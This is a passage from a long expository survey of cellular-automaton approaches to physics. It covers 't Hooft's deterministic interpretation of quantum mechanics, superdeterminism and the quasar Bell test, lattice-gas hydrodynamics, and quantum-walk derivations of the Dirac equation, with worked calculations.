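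The project holds that a specific rule can be wrong but that the framework is harder to test. *Brainstorming about the geometric structures in the Wolfram model of fundamental physics* (2020) quotes its answer that the framework is "not as directly amenable to experimental falsification", and that a successful fundamental theory incompatible with the framework would count against it. The framework has since become even more general. *Ruliology* (2023) defines Wolfram models to cover many kinds of rewriting systems, including cellular automata, which Wolfram had abandoned because they had too much structure.

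*Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* (December 2025) treats a Wolfram model as any rewriting system with a chosen starting state, and uses multiway systems to obtain quantum gates, the elementary operations of a quantum computer. The gates can show that multiway systems can represent quantum computations, but they don't help to choose a rule for our universe, because the same gates could run in any universe with quantum mechanics.

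## 't Hooft's automaton beneath quantum mechanics

Wolfram's project looks for quantum mechanics in a network that follows many histories at once, while Gerard 't Hooft, a Dutch physicist who shared the 1999 Nobel Prize for work on the theory of the weak nuclear force, uses a single history. *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* ('t Hooft 2014) proposes that a deterministic automaton, probably at about the Planck scale, produces everything that happens. On this view, quantum mechanics is a method for calculating the automaton's large-scale behaviour without knowing the states of its cells.

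't Hooft calls his theory "highly speculative" and does not expect it to improve on the predictions of quantum mechanics. But he thinks very few quantum theories have a deterministic system beneath them. If the quantum theory that describes our world is one of them, requiring such a system would narrow the search for a theory that includes gravity.

### The three-state cogwheel

't Hooft's basic example is a wheel with three positions. At each tick it goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. Write its state as a column of three numbers, with a 1 for the position it is in and 0 for the others. One tick then multiplies the column by the matrix

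```
      0 0 1
U  =  1 0 0
      0 1 0
```

which turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1), and (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0). Any reversible rule on finitely many configurations has a matrix like this, with a single 1 in every row and column. Mathematicians call it a permutation matrix.

Quantum mechanics also advances a state by multiplying it by a matrix. A state has a definite energy E if the matrix only multiplies it by a number. For a tick of length δt that number is e^(−iEδt), in units where the reduced Planck constant is 1. To find such states for the wheel, let ω = e^(2πi/3), a complex number with ω³ = 1 and 1 + ω + ω² = 0. Then

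```
U (1, 1,  1 )  =  (1,  1, 1 )  =  1  × (1, 1,  1 )
U (1, ω,  ω²)  =  (ω², 1, ω )  =  ω² × (1, ω,  ω²)
U (1, ω², ω )  =  (ω,  1, ω²)  =  ω  × (1, ω², ω )
```

Since ω² = e^(−2πi/3) and ω = e^(−4πi/3), the three energies are 0, 2π/(3δt) and 4π/(3δt). They are equally spaced, like the three energy levels of a spin-one atom in a weak magnetic field.

Adding the three columns on the right gives (3, 0, 0). So a wheel in position 1 is also an equal superposition of three energies, although nothing about the wheel is uncertain.

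The Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum states, also applies between ticks. For a wheel that starts at position 1, it gives probabilities after half a tick of 4/9 for position 1, 4/9 for position 2 and 1/9 for position 3. After a full tick, the wheel is certain to be at position 2. The wheel has no state between ticks, and 't Hooft suggests using the equation to define one. If a tick lasts about as long as the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, no experiment could detect the difference.

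Every reversible automaton on a finite grid is a collection of such wheels, because each of its histories is a cycle. Fredkin's reversible XOR rule on a ring of five cells returned to its starting pair of rows after ten ticks, so that history is a wheel with ten positions and ten equally spaced energies. No history passes from one wheel to another, so we may add a different constant to each wheel's energies. The combined list of energies can then look as irregular as that of a real system.

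This shows that quantum notation can describe any reversible automaton, but not that any automaton behaves like an electron. In the basis of the wheel's positions, the matrix contains only zeros and ones, so two amplitudes never arrive at the same position and can't cancel. Interference has to come from describing the automaton in a different basis.

### Real states and templates

't Hooft uses the term "ontological states" for the states the world can actually be in. For the wheel, these are the three positions. Any other combination of amplitudes is a template, a tool for calculating. The square of each amplitude's size gives the probability that the wheel is in the corresponding position. Templates obey the same equation as the ontological states, because multiplying a sum by U gives the same result as multiplying each part by U and adding the results.

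't Hooft illustrates the difference with an operator that swaps the Earth and Mars. Doing the swap twice changes nothing, so the operator's possible values are +1 and −1. By the rules of quantum mechanics it counts as observable, and the actual solar system is an equal superposition of a +1 state and a −1 state. Nobody can measure the operator, but we don't feel that a fact is missing, because we know that the real variables are the positions and velocities of the planets. For electrons and photons we don't know the real variables, so we can't tell which quantum observables are like the Earth–Mars swap.

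't Hooft regards all the states physicists work with, such as the hydrogen atom, as templates. He counts even empty space as a template, which lets him explain radioactive decay. If a radioactive nucleus were a fixed pattern like a glider, every copy would decay after the same number of ticks, and explaining the observed spread of lifetimes would take millions of slightly different gliders. He supposes instead that the cells around each nucleus are in a different state every time and act on it like a stream of random numbers. Unlike the grid in Fredkin's Salt automata, this vacuum would have to be equally active everywhere for the half-life to be the same everywhere.

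This changes the status of the Born rule, which says that the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. At the start of an experiment, a template assigns a probability to each ontological state. Each state evolves with certainty into one final state and keeps its probability, so the squared amplitudes at the end match those at the start. In 't Hooft's summary, "What has been put in, comes out unchanged." That is correct, but it leaves the initial probabilities unexplained. He postulates that the templates physicists use give the right probabilities for the automaton's initial states, and does not derive this from the automaton.

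't Hooft's theory needs no special law for measurement. An experiment starts in one ontological state and ends in one, with Erwin Schrödinger's cat, whose life depends on a quantum event, either dead or alive. In the standard account, a system's state collapses when somebody measures it, and the cat seems to be both dead and alive until then.

This works only if large-scale facts, like the position of a planet or the state of a cat, are facts about the ontological states. He takes this as an axiom but also argues for it. Suppose that a small region inside a planet has only a one-in-a-million chance of being in a state that could not occur in empty space. If the planet has ten billion such regions, the chance that none of them is in such a state is about e^(−10,000). The planet's presence is therefore virtually certain to show up in the cells.

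### Energy that is local and has a minimum

In real physics, the Hamiltonian is the total energy and also determines how states change. It is a sum of contributions from small regions, and its lowest value is the energy of the vacuum. Without a lowest value, any state could split into one part with more energy and another with less, and nothing would be stable.

't Hooft can always find a Hamiltonian for a reversible automaton, but he has difficulty finding one that is local and also has a minimum energy. The energies of a wheel all lie between 0 and 2π/δt, however large the automaton is, whereas two distant copies of a system should have twice the energy of one. The direct formula for the Hamiltonian adds up the automaton's moves over n ticks, for every n, with weights that fall only as 1/n. The term for n ticks links cells n steps apart, and in three dimensions the number of cells within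 reach grows as n³, so the energy at one place depends heavily on distant cells.

Another method builds the Hamiltonian from local pieces. Suppose the rule updates the even cells and then the odd ones, and that the Hamiltonians A and B generate the two half-steps. If the order of the half-steps made no difference, the whole Hamiltonian would be A + B. Since it does, there are corrections, whose sign depends on which half-step comes first:

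H = A + B − (i/2)(AB − BA) + …

Each further term reaches slightly further across the grid, and the total grows with volume as it should. But the series does not seem to converge. 't Hooft suspects that it does for states with energies far below the Planck energy, but he has no proof. *A Baker-Campbell-Hausdorff formula for the logarithm of permutations* (2020) finds a small case where the series ends after finitely many terms. Four two-state cells swap values among themselves, and their 16 configurations form three wheels of four positions, one wheel of two, and two configurations that never change. We can infer little from this about a large automaton, where each further term brings in more cells.

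### The models in hand

't Hooft's method works most simply for the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. As a wheel gains more and more positions, and its tick shortens so that one turn always takes the same time T, its energies become 0, 2π/T, 4π/T and so on without limit, which is the spacing of a quantum oscillator's levels. An oscillator is therefore equivalent to a pointer moving steadily round a circle. In *The Hidden Ontological Variable in Quantum Harmonic Oscillators* (2024), 't Hooft argues that an experiment on an oscillator that begins in one ontological state always ends in one. The oscillator suits his method because its levels are equally spaced. A hydrogen atom's levels crowd together as the energy rises, so the atom can't be a single wheel and must be part of something larger.

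't Hooft also has deterministic models of massless particles on a line and of massless particles resembling neutrinos in three dimensions, as well as a suggestive treatment of vibrating strings. He solves the energy problem for the neutrinos with an idea of Paul Dirac's. Half the energy levels are negative, so he fills all of them with particles and calls the result the vacuum. Two such particles cannot share a level, so no particle can fall into the filled ones.

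None of these particles interact. The neutrino model actually describes moving sheets, and 't Hooft writes that he does not know how to give the sheets local deterministic interactions. He proposes starting with free particles and adding rare, small deviations from their rule, but has not worked this out.

Others have continued with small chains of two-state cells. *Cellular automaton ontology, bits, qubits, and the Dirac equation* (2024) studies strictly deterministic chains whose updates only rearrange the cells' values, whereas Christof Wetterich builds his particle theories from probabilistic automata. *The Dirac Equation, Mass and Arithmetic by Permutations of Automaton States* (2025) acknowledges that no ontological model yet produces quantum fluctuations deterministically.

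### Fast wheels

't Hooft later tried a more general construction. In *Fast Vacuum Fluctuations and the Emergence of Quantum Mechanics* (2020), he added variables that change too quickly for anyone to follow, perhaps the effects of unknown, very heavy particles. In *Explicit construction of Local Hidden Variables for any quantum theory* (2021), he claimed that a classical system with such variables can mimic any quantum model to any finite accuracy.

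Suppose a particle can be in one of two places, and each place has its own fast wheel. The particle changes places whenever both wheels are at a marked position. If one wheel has three positions and the other four, they meet at the mark once every 12 ticks. An observer who can't follow the wheels must treat all their positions as equally likely. 't Hooft calculates that the particle then obeys a Schrödinger equation. With these wheels, its state turns through a right angle in 12 ticks, which is one complete change of place.

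We can check this by counting. After 3 ticks, the wheels have met the mark from 3 of their 12 starting positions, so the chance that the particle has moved is 25%. The Schrödinger equation gives sin²(22.5°), which is about 15%. The two agree after 6 ticks and after 12, but they differ widely early in the cycle. One hundredth of the way through a longer cycle, the count gives 1% and the equation about 0.025%. Both figures depend only on how much of the cycle has passed, so larger wheels don't bring them closer.

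't Hooft's calculation assumes that the fast variables stay in their lowest energy state, spread evenly whatever the particle does. In the count they don't stay that way, because the starting positions that have passed the mark go with one place and the rest with the other. He presented his formula as a first approximation and had not calculated the corrections. He attributes the steadiness of the fast variables to a smearing of physical states in time. This calculation is not enough to support the claim to cover every quantum model.

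The 2021 construction can be local, since each pair of wheels can act only on neighbouring places. But 't Hooft says the problem is special relativity, because the construction needs a lattice. He expects the solution to involve general relativity, which he says he cannot handle at present.

### Why he allows information loss

The wheels above are all reversible. 't Hooft also considers rules that lose information, as Life's rule does. Take five states with the updates

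4 → 5 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 1.

States 3 and 5 both lead to 1, so the matrix no longer has a single 1 in each row. 't Hooft repairs this by grouping states that reach the same state after the same number of steps. States 3 and 5 form one class, states 2 and 4 another, and state 1 is alone. The three classes follow each other in a cycle, so they have the same energies as the three-state cogwheel. Quantum mechanics would describe the classes and be reversible, although the rule beneath it is not.

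If this is right, the reversibility of known physics doesn't exclude an irreversible rule like Life's, which 't Hooft calls his pet example. A block and the same block with one cell missing both become the full block at the next tick, so they would count as one quantum state.

Black holes are one of his main reasons for wanting this. Calculations by Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking imply that the information a region can hold is proportional to its surface area, at roughly one bit per square Planck length. An ordinary lattice holds far more. A cube with 100 two-state cells along each edge holds a million bits but has only 60,000 cell faces on its surface. If the rule destroys most of the information inside, the number of classes could be much smaller than the number of configurations. He also hopes that information loss explains why large-scale events have a direction in time, and that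 it might make the violation of Bell's inequality easier to accept. His detailed models mostly leave out information loss because it makes the mathematics harder.

### Photons, filters and mouse droppings

A local automaton with a single history can exceed the CHSH bound of 2 only if statistical independence fails. 't Hooft accepts this and works out how the hidden variables would have to be correlated with the measurement settings.

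Two photons leave a source with the same hidden polarisation angle c and reach Alice's filter, set at angle a, and Bob's, set at b. Each photon passes if c is within 45° of the filter's direction, and otherwise reflects. If every c is equally likely, filters 22.5° apart give matching results 75% of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts about 85%. 't Hooft shows that the model gives exactly the quantum result for all settings if the probability of c is proportional to

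|sin(4c − 2a − 2b)|.

If Alice's filter is at 22.5° and Bob's is at 0°, the source never emits pairs at 11.25°, and pairs at 33.75° are among the most common. If Bob turns his filter to 45°, the source never emits pairs at 33.75°, and pairs at 11.25° are among the most common, even if the pairs leave the source before Bob decides to turn it.

The correlation is also well hidden because it involves all three angles at once. If we average over any one of them, the other two are uncorrelated, so comparing Alice's settings with Bob's would not reveal it.

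't Hooft calls this formula the mouse dropping function, after a suggestion in a blog discussion. Alice and Bob each bring a caged mouse and choose their settings by whether the number of its droppings is odd or even. The photons' polarisation must then be correlated with the mice's digestion.

The formula gives the quantum value of 2.83 only because 't Hooft solved for a function that would. If the distribution of c can depend on the settings in any way, other functions can give any value up to 4. To explain why experiments do not exceed 2.83, superdeterminism needs a law that selects the right distribution.

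### Conservation of ontological states

't Hooft's answer is a conservation law under which ontological states always evolve into ontological states, and superpositions into superpositions. When Bob measures a photon at 0°, the world is in an ontological state in which that measurement has a definite result. If Bob had turned his filter to 45°, the same photon would have been in a superposition with respect to the new setting. No such state can occur, so a world in which Bob turns his filter must also have a different past, with a different photon. 't Hooft compares this to the conservation of angular momentum, where the present value also fixes the past one.

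't Hooft admits that the photons then carry information about settings that Alice and Bob have not yet chosen, and calls the apparent conspiracy "a feature, not a bug". He points out that distant correlations are common in physics. In a liquid near its critical point, density fluctuations are correlated over long distances without any signal travelling faster than light.

But the conservation law is true of any deterministic automaton. Fredkin's ring of five cells obeys it, since each configuration leads to exactly one other. A large reversible automaton obeys it too, even if it starts from a random configuration with each cell independent of the rest. Such an automaton would stay within the bound of 2 if separate groups of cells determined the settings and the photons. 't Hooft's law alone therefore doesn't produce the mouse dropping function. The initial state must also contain the correlations,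 and he looks for them in vacuum fluctuations. Known forces between neighbouring molecules produce the correlations in a liquid, but nobody has shown how an automaton's vacuum would come to have the required ones.

Many writers frame the issue as one of free will, because Bell's assumption seems to be that experimenters choose freely. Hossenfelder (2020), a physicist who defends superdeterminism, replies in her guide to the subject, *Superdeterminism*, that free will is an issue for every deterministic theory. The correlations would be just as puzzling if experimenters rolled dice to choose the settings.

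### Settings from quasar light

If something in the past arranged both the settings and the photons, experimenters can at least try to limit how recently it could have done so. 't Hooft had discussed one way to do this, using light from quasars on opposite sides of the sky to choose the settings. Quasars are the very bright centres of distant galaxies.

*Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (2018) reports such a test on the island of La Palma. A source there produced pairs of photons with entangled polarisations, while two telescopes, the William Herschel Telescope and the Telescopio Nazionale Galileo, collected light from two different quasars. Whenever a quasar photon arrived, the equipment checked whether it was redder or bluer than a fixed wavelength and set the polarisation measurement on that side accordingly. It did this too quickly for a signal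 travelling at the speed of light to reach the other side in time to affect the measurement there. The light from the nearer quasar had set out about 7.8 billion years ago.

The results violated the Bell inequality by 9.3 standard deviations. If a local mechanism produced this violation by correlating the settings with the source, it must have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago. This excludes 96% of the region of space and time that could have influenced the experiment. An earlier test of the same kind, which used stars in our own galaxy, showed only that such a mechanism must have acted at least about 600 years ago.

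The conclusion assumes that the detected photons were a fair sample of all the pairs and that nothing altered the colours of the quasar light on the way. Under these assumptions, the test rules out any recent common cause, such as a laboratory event that influenced both the source and the settings.

The test does not rule out 't Hooft's position, because no choice of light source can remove a correlation that dates from the Big Bang. He had already written that quasar light must also follow the mouse dropping function, because the quasars and the source share a past in the early universe, before a period of rapid expansion separated them. The test makes his position look stranger, though, since the correlation has to survive billions of years of travel and then show up in the colour of single photons.

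### Conspiracy or law

Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected in 1976 that a failure of statistical independence would amount to a conspiracy. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen restates the objection in *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (2020). Experimenters divide a large collection of particle pairs into groups, one for each combination of settings. A superdeterminist must hold that the groups differ systematically, so that each has the statistics its own measurement will reveal, although the whole collection does not. The groups must differ this way no matter what divides the pairs, whether mice, computers or quasars. Chen thinks this "would seem to require some extraordinary conspiracies in Nature".

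The usual comparison is with a drug trial. If patients with a good chance of recovery could always end up in the treated group, however doctors assigned them, no trial could show that a drug works. Baas and Le Bihan (2020), in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*, argue that superdeterminism makes it hard to justify assuming independence in the rest of science. Hossenfelder denies that superdeterminism threatens science. A defender can say that doctors have good evidence of independence for objects as large as patients, but that nobody has tested it separately for the hidden variables of single photons. This is reasonable, but it makes the correlation harder to explain, since the settings may depend on large objects such as mice.

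The physicist Tim Palmer makes a more ambitious reply in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023). He argues that although a conspiracy would violate statistical independence, independence can also fail without one. Deriving the bound of 2 requires supposing that the same particle could have met a different setting. If the laws allow no world in which that happens, the supposition is false and the violation needs no conspiracy. In Palmer's theory, numerical restrictions on the possible quantum states exclude such worlds. 't Hooft intends his ban on superpositions of real states to exclude them too.

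*Patterns in the fabric of nature* (2012) gives a familiar example of a law that restricts what can exist together. By Gauss's law, the electric field over a closed surface fixes the charge inside it. A room can't contain a different charge and have the same field at its walls, yet nobody calls this a conspiracy. If statistical independence fails because of a law of this kind, the correlation no longer looks like an accident.

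Gauss's law is a short equation that applies to every charge, and we can check it at any surface, but nobody has written down the corresponding law that links polarisations, filters and mice. Baas and Le Bihan add that superdeterminists must treat at least some laws as summaries of the patterns in the world's history, rather than as rules that produce each moment from the last. This fits badly with a cellular automaton, whose rule only produces the next configuration. An automaton can also have a restriction on its starting configurations, but then the restriction, not the rule, explains the correlations.

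*From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) argues that the problem remains even if the correlations follow from a law. Experimenters will still believe that they are testing representative samples when they are not, whether the cause is a special initial state, luck or a law that forbids certain combinations. This objection doesn't depend on the correlations being improbable.

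Superdeterminists have a better answer to critics who say that no theory could be built on their idea. *Aspects of Superdeterminism Made Intuitive* (2022) regards the complaints about free will and conspiracy as partly metaphysical, but accepts that superdeterminism would fail as physics if it never produced a theory. Toy models exist, and 't Hooft's theory makes one prediction that could refute it.

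### What a quantum computer could refute

If a classical automaton underlies the world, a quantum computer is part of that automaton and can't do more than the automaton does. A similar prediction came from Wolfram's project, but 't Hooft specifies the limit. In his account, a quantum computer may vastly outperform ordinary machines, but it can't outperform an imaginary classical computer that fills the same space with one memory site per Planck volume and performs one operation per site in each Planck time. He says his theory is false if engineers build a quantum computer that exceeds this limit.

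A cubic metre of such a computer would have about 10¹⁰⁴ sites and perform about 10¹⁴⁷ operations per second. With known methods, it could factor the 617-digit numbers that protect much internet traffic in far less than a second, so a quantum computer that broke those codes would not count against 't Hooft's claim. His own example is factoring a number with millions of digits. For a million digits, the best known method for ordinary computers would need something like 10⁶⁶⁰ steps, far too many even for this imaginary computer. Unless somebody finds a much faster classical method, a quantum computer that factored such a number would refute his claim.

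## Lattice rules that yield known equations: fluids and the Dirac equation

Zuse, Fredkin, Wolfram and 't Hooft all hoped that a lattice rule would give known physics at large scales. Physicists have derived such a result in two cases. Some automata behave like a fluid at large enough scales, and some lattices of quantum systems behave like non-interacting relativistic particles.

### A gas on a square grid

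Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau devised the first fully discrete gas in the 1970s to study statistical physics. Each point of a square grid holds up to four particles, at most one for each direction along the grid lines. In the first half of each tick, if a point holds exactly two particles moving in opposite directions, both turn 90 degrees. In every other case, the particles pass through each other. In the second half, every particle moves one step.

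Two particles moving in opposite directions have zero total momentum before and after they collide, so the rule conserves momentum as well as the number of particles. It is also reversible, because a second collision of the same kind restores the particles' original directions. The gas resembles Zuse's plane of arrows, except that such particles turn aside instead of cancelling as Zuse's arrows did.

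This gas carries sound, but it doesn't flow like a real fluid. Only particles moving left or right have horizontal momentum, and they stay in their row. A collision adds or removes one left-mover and one right-mover together, so the horizontal momentum of each row never changes. If the upper half of the grid flows right and the lower half flows left, the two streams slide past each other forever, whereas friction in a real fluid would slow them. Boghosian's *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* gives equations for this gas in which friction does slow the two streams if they run along the diagonals. The drag on an obstacle also depends on the obstacle's orientation relative to the grid.

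### Six directions

In 1986, Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Pomeau, and at the same time Wolfram, found that a triangular grid solves this problem. Every point has six neighbours, so particles can move in six directions, 60 degrees apart. Two particles that meet head-on both turn 60 degrees, either clockwise or anticlockwise, with the direction chosen at random or by a fixed scheme.

*Lattice Gas Hydrodynamics in Two and Three Dimensions* (Frisch, d'Humières and colleagues, 1987) explains why head-on collisions alone aren't enough. The six directions form three opposite pairs, and a head-on collision doesn't change the difference between the numbers of particles moving in the two directions of any pair. The gas would therefore conserve three differences. Momentum in a plane has only two components, so the gas would have an extra conserved quantity that real fluids don't have. Adding a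 second collision, in which three particles that meet at 120 degrees all turn back, solves this. It changes all three differences but keeps the particles' total momentum at zero.

Some false conservation laws remain. A particle with vertical momentum moves to an adjacent row at every tick, so the even and odd rows exchange all their vertical momentum, and the two amounts never mix. The same happens for rows along the grid's other two directions. If the even and odd amounts start unequal, the gas can produce flows that no real fluid would show.

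We can see why six directions work and four don't by choosing any direction in the plane, finding the angle θ between it and each direction in which particles can move, and adding powers of cos θ.

| | Square grid, along an axis | Square grid, along a diagonal | Six directions, along one of them | Six directions, halfway between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cos²θ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of cos⁴θ | 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
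| Sum of cos⁶θ | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.69 |

Pressure depends on the squares of the particles' velocity components, with one factor for the momentum a particle carries and one for the speed at which it carries it. The sum of these squares over the particles' possible directions is the same along any line, so sound travels equally fast in all directions even on the square grid. Friction and the momentum carried by the flow depend on fourth powers, because the flow also changes how many particles move in each direction. The sum of fourth powers varies with direction by a factor of two on the square grid, but is constant on a grid with six directions.

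With only six directions of motion, the gas stops being isotropic in terms that involve the sixth power of the particle velocity. These terms are proportional to the fourth power of the flow speed, so they are tiny if the gas flows much more slowly than its particles move.

No regular lattice in three dimensions passes the fourth-power test. A four-dimensional lattice with 24 directions does pass, and dropping its fourth coordinate gives a usable gas in three dimensions. Twelve of the directions become diagonals such as (1, 1, 0), and the other twelve land in pairs on the six axis directions. The fourth powers of the particles' speeds then add up to 12 along every line.

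With these symmetries, Frisch and colleagues derived the Navier–Stokes equation, the standard equation for the flow of water and slow flows of air. Their derivation assumes that the gas stays close to local equilibrium. In two dimensions, the viscosity, or internal friction, also keeps changing slightly with the size of the flow. Rothman and Zaleski's *Lattice-gas models of phase separation* reproduces an early simulation with six directions, in which eddies peel off behind a flat plate much as they do in a real fluid.

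Rothman and Zaleski note that, apart from a few pathological choices, the collision rules affect only quantities such as the viscosity, not the form of the equation. This makes lattice gases useful, but it also means we can infer very little about the underlying rule from the form of a large-scale equation. Water, for example, also obeys the Navier–Stokes equation, though its molecules don't move on a triangular grid.

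### Galilean invariance

Newton's laws have no preferred frame, a symmetry known as Galilean invariance. The lattice gas lacks it because all its particles move at the same speed. If we add a constant velocity to every particle of a gas at rest, we get speeds that the rule doesn't allow. The resulting equation for slow flow is

∂u/∂t + g u·∇u = −∇P + ν∇²u, with g = (3 − ρ)/(6 − ρ)

where u is the flow's velocity, P is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and ρ is the average number of particles per point. In a real fluid g is 1.

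The term with g describes how a flow carries its own eddies along, so an eddy in a steady wind drifts at g times the wind's speed. With one particle per point, it drifts at 40% of the wind's speed. With three, half the maximum, it doesn't drift, and with four it drifts upwind.

If the density is nearly uniform, rescaling time to t′ = gt and viscosity to ν′ = ν/g turns the equation into the Navier–Stokes equation. With one particle per point, 2.5 ticks equal one unit of the new time.

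The remedy fails if the flow also carries something such as heat or a dissolved chemical, because it usually carries these with a different factor. d'Humières, Lallemand and Searby, in *Numerical Experiments on Lattice Gases*, tested Galilean invariance in simulations and found cases where the standard gas is inadequate. Boghosian notes that adding particles with other speeds can bring g to 1.

We would learn little about relativity even from a perfect lattice fluid, because a fluid has its own rest frame. An observer moving through air can find her speed by timing sounds sent ahead and behind. In the six-direction gas, sound moves at about 0.71 steps per tick relative to the grid, so she could find her speed relative to the grid in the same way. The same experiment with light shows no difference between the two directions, however the laboratory moves. A lattice theory of light therefore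 has to produce waves that are round for every observer, whereas a lattice gas only has to do this for an observer at rest on the grid.

### Feynman's argument against classical cells

Lattice gases are classical. In his 1981 lecture, Feynman argued that a local classical machine could not imitate quantum systems, even with random elements. His example was a pair of photons that always do the same thing when they meet filters set at the same angle. If one filter is turned by 30 degrees, quantum mechanics predicts that the photons do the same thing in cos²(30°) = 3/4 of cases.

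Suppose instead that each photon carries a fixed outcome for every filter angle. A photon that passes a filter at 0° never passes one at 90°, so its outcome must change in at least one of the three 30° steps between them. On average, the outcome therefore changes in at least one third of these steps, and the two photons can agree in at most two thirds of cases when their filters are 30° apart. Feynman remarked that a classical calculation could give the right results only if some of its probabilities were negative.

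This argument is related to the CHSH inequality and rests on the same assumptions, so it doesn't rule out 't Hooft's approach. Quantum cellular automata avoid its conclusion in a different way, by using quantum cells.

### A quantum walk on a line

The simplest useful example follows a single particle on a line of cells. The particle moves either right or left, and the state gives an amplitude for each cell and each direction, R(x) and L(x). At every tick,

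new R(x) = n R(x − 1) + i m L(x)

new L(x) = n L(x + 1) + i m R(x)

where n² + m² = 1. In words, the particle moves on with amplitude n, or stays where it is and turns round with amplitude im. Here is a right-mover that starts in cell 0, with n = 0.8 and m = 0.6:

```
cell     −2         −1         0          1          2          3
tick 0                         R 1
tick 1                         L 0.6i     R 0.8
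tick 2              L 0.48i    R −0.36    L 0.48i    R 0.64
tick 3   L 0.384i   R −0.288   L 0.168i   R −0.576   L 0.384i   R 0.512
```

The squared sizes of the amplitudes in each row add up to 1. At tick 3, a left-mover in cell 0 may have arrived from cell 1, with amplitude 0.8 × 0.48i = 0.384i, or turned around in cell 0, with amplitude 0.6i × (−0.36) = −0.216i. These partly cancel, leaving 0.168i, so the chance of finding a left-mover there is 0.168² ≈ 3%, compared with about 19% without interference. Counting paths in a Wolfram network can't produce such cancellation.

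A wave on this line is described by k, the angle by which its phase changes from one cell to the next, and ω, the angle by which it changes per tick. The rule requires

cos ω = √(1 − m²) cos k.

When k and m are small, this reduces to ω² ≈ k² + m², which is relativity's relation between energy ω, momentum k and mass m if light moves at one cell per tick. Mass here measures a particle's tendency to reverse direction. A particle with m = 0 never reverses, so it always moves at the speed of light.

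For m = 0.1 and k = 0.1, both formulas give an energy of 0.1414 and differ by less than one part in a million. The agreement is unusually close here because the leading correction vanishes when k equals m. At k = 0.2 they differ by 0.1%. At k = 3, where a wavelength is barely two cells, the lattice formula gives 2.968 and the relativistic one gives 3.002, a difference of about 1%.

The speeds differ much more. A particle's speed is the rate at which ω rises with k. At k = 3, the speed is 0.9994 in relativity but only 0.81 on the lattice. The lattice speed is greatest at k = π/2 and falls to zero at k = π, so increasing the particle's momentum beyond π/2 slows it down.

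### Deriving the Dirac equation

The walk above was chosen with its result in mind. D'Ariano and Perinotti (2013), in *Derivation of the Dirac Equation from Principles of Information Processing*, ask instead which quantum automata are possible at all under five conditions:

- The rule is linear, so each new amplitude is a weighted sum of the old ones.
- It preserves total probability and can be reversed.
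- Each cell interacts with a limited number of others.
- All cells are equivalent.
- All directions out of a cell are equivalent.

D'Ariano and Perinotti assume that all cells are equivalent, without first placing them in a space. This equivalence forces the pattern of interactions to form a network that looks the same from every cell. They then consider only regular lattices that match ordinary three-dimensional space at large scales, which leaves three candidates.

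If each cell has only one amplitude, the only rule that meets the conditions is the one that changes nothing. With two amplitudes per cell, two of the three lattices allow no rule. The third, in which each cell interacts with the eight cells at the corners of a cube around it, allows four. At long wavelengths these rules give Weyl's equation, which describes massless particles with spin one-half. The two amplitudes in each cell represent the spin.

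D'Ariano and Perinotti then couple two of these automata. The conditions allow essentially one local coupling, which introduces the same numbers n and m as the walk on a line. At long wavelengths and for small m, the result is the Dirac equation, which describes electrons. Paul Dirac derived it by requiring quantum mechanics to agree with special relativity, but D'Ariano and Perinotti don't assume relativity.

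Some of the derivation's results are built into its assumptions. The number of dimensions is a choice, and linearity excludes interactions from the start. *A Matter of Principle* (2015), a sympathetic review, calls the approach a major step but notes that it was at an early stage and had so far produced only the Dirac equation.

### What happens to Lorentz symmetry

D'Ariano and Perinotti assume that each tick lasts one Planck time. For a proton moving at an ordinary relativistic speed, they calculate that the automaton and the Dirac equation agree well for about 2.2 × 10⁵⁷ ticks, or 3.7 million years. For a particle as energetic as the most extreme cosmic rays, the agreement lasts about 5 × 10⁻²⁸ seconds.

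The lattice's top speed is √3 times the speed of light. The rule therefore allows travel faster than light, but at long wavelengths the probability of this is negligible. Zuse had guessed that the cells of space might switch faster than light moves.

The size of the violation follows from the formula for a massless particle in one of these automata,

cos ω = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b sin c

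where a, b and c are the three components of the momentum divided by √3. For small momenta this gives

ω ≈ q + abc/q, with q = √(a² + b² + c²).

The first term agrees with relativity. The second makes a particle's speed depend on its direction, by a fraction of up to about 0.38 times the ratio of its energy to the Planck energy. Particles are faster than light along some diagonals and slower in the opposite directions. This deviation is proportional to the energy, so it is far easier to detect than the deviation on the cubic grid that Beane and colleagues imagined, which grows as the square of the energy. The formula is for matter, but if photons also obeyed it, the gamma-ray-burst tests would already rule out many orientations of the lattice.

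D'Ariano and Perinotti describe the symmetry of special relativity as distorted at high energies. The lattice's relation between energy and momentum can still be the same for all observers if a change of observer transforms momentum in a more complicated way than in special relativity. All observers then agree on a particular energy as well as on the speed of light. Theories of this kind, known as doubly special relativity, have trouble describing large objects, because the total momentum of several particles is no longer the sum of their individual momenta.

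The automaton also avoids the argument of Collins and his co-authors, but only because its particles don't interact. The five conditions give no reason to expect that the top speeds would still agree if the particles did interact.

### Fermion doubling

The formula for massless particles has an unwanted solution. If a = b = π/2 and c = −π/2, the cosines are zero, the product of the sines is −1, and ω is zero. So a wave slightly longer than the distance between neighbouring cells has no energy, like a wave of infinite length. Waves with nearly the same a, b and c behave as a second kind of massless particle with the opposite handedness, meaning that its spin is reversed relative to its direction of motion. D'Ariano and Perinotti note that their automaton has this problem, known as fermion doubling.

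Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that a wide class of lattice theories must have these extra particles, called doublers. On a one-dimensional lattice with continuous time, the energy is a continuous function of the wave number k. It repeats whenever k grows by 2π, because k and k + 2π describe the same wave on the lattice. A massless right-mover appears where the energy rises through zero. The energy must fall through zero again before it can repeat, and a left-mover appears there. If the energy is sin k, for example, there is a right-mover at k = 0 and a left-mover at k = π.

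In three dimensions, a similar argument shows that every left-handed particle comes with a right-handed one. The theorem assumes that the interactions fall off quickly with distance and are the same everywhere, and that the particles carry an exactly conserved charge.

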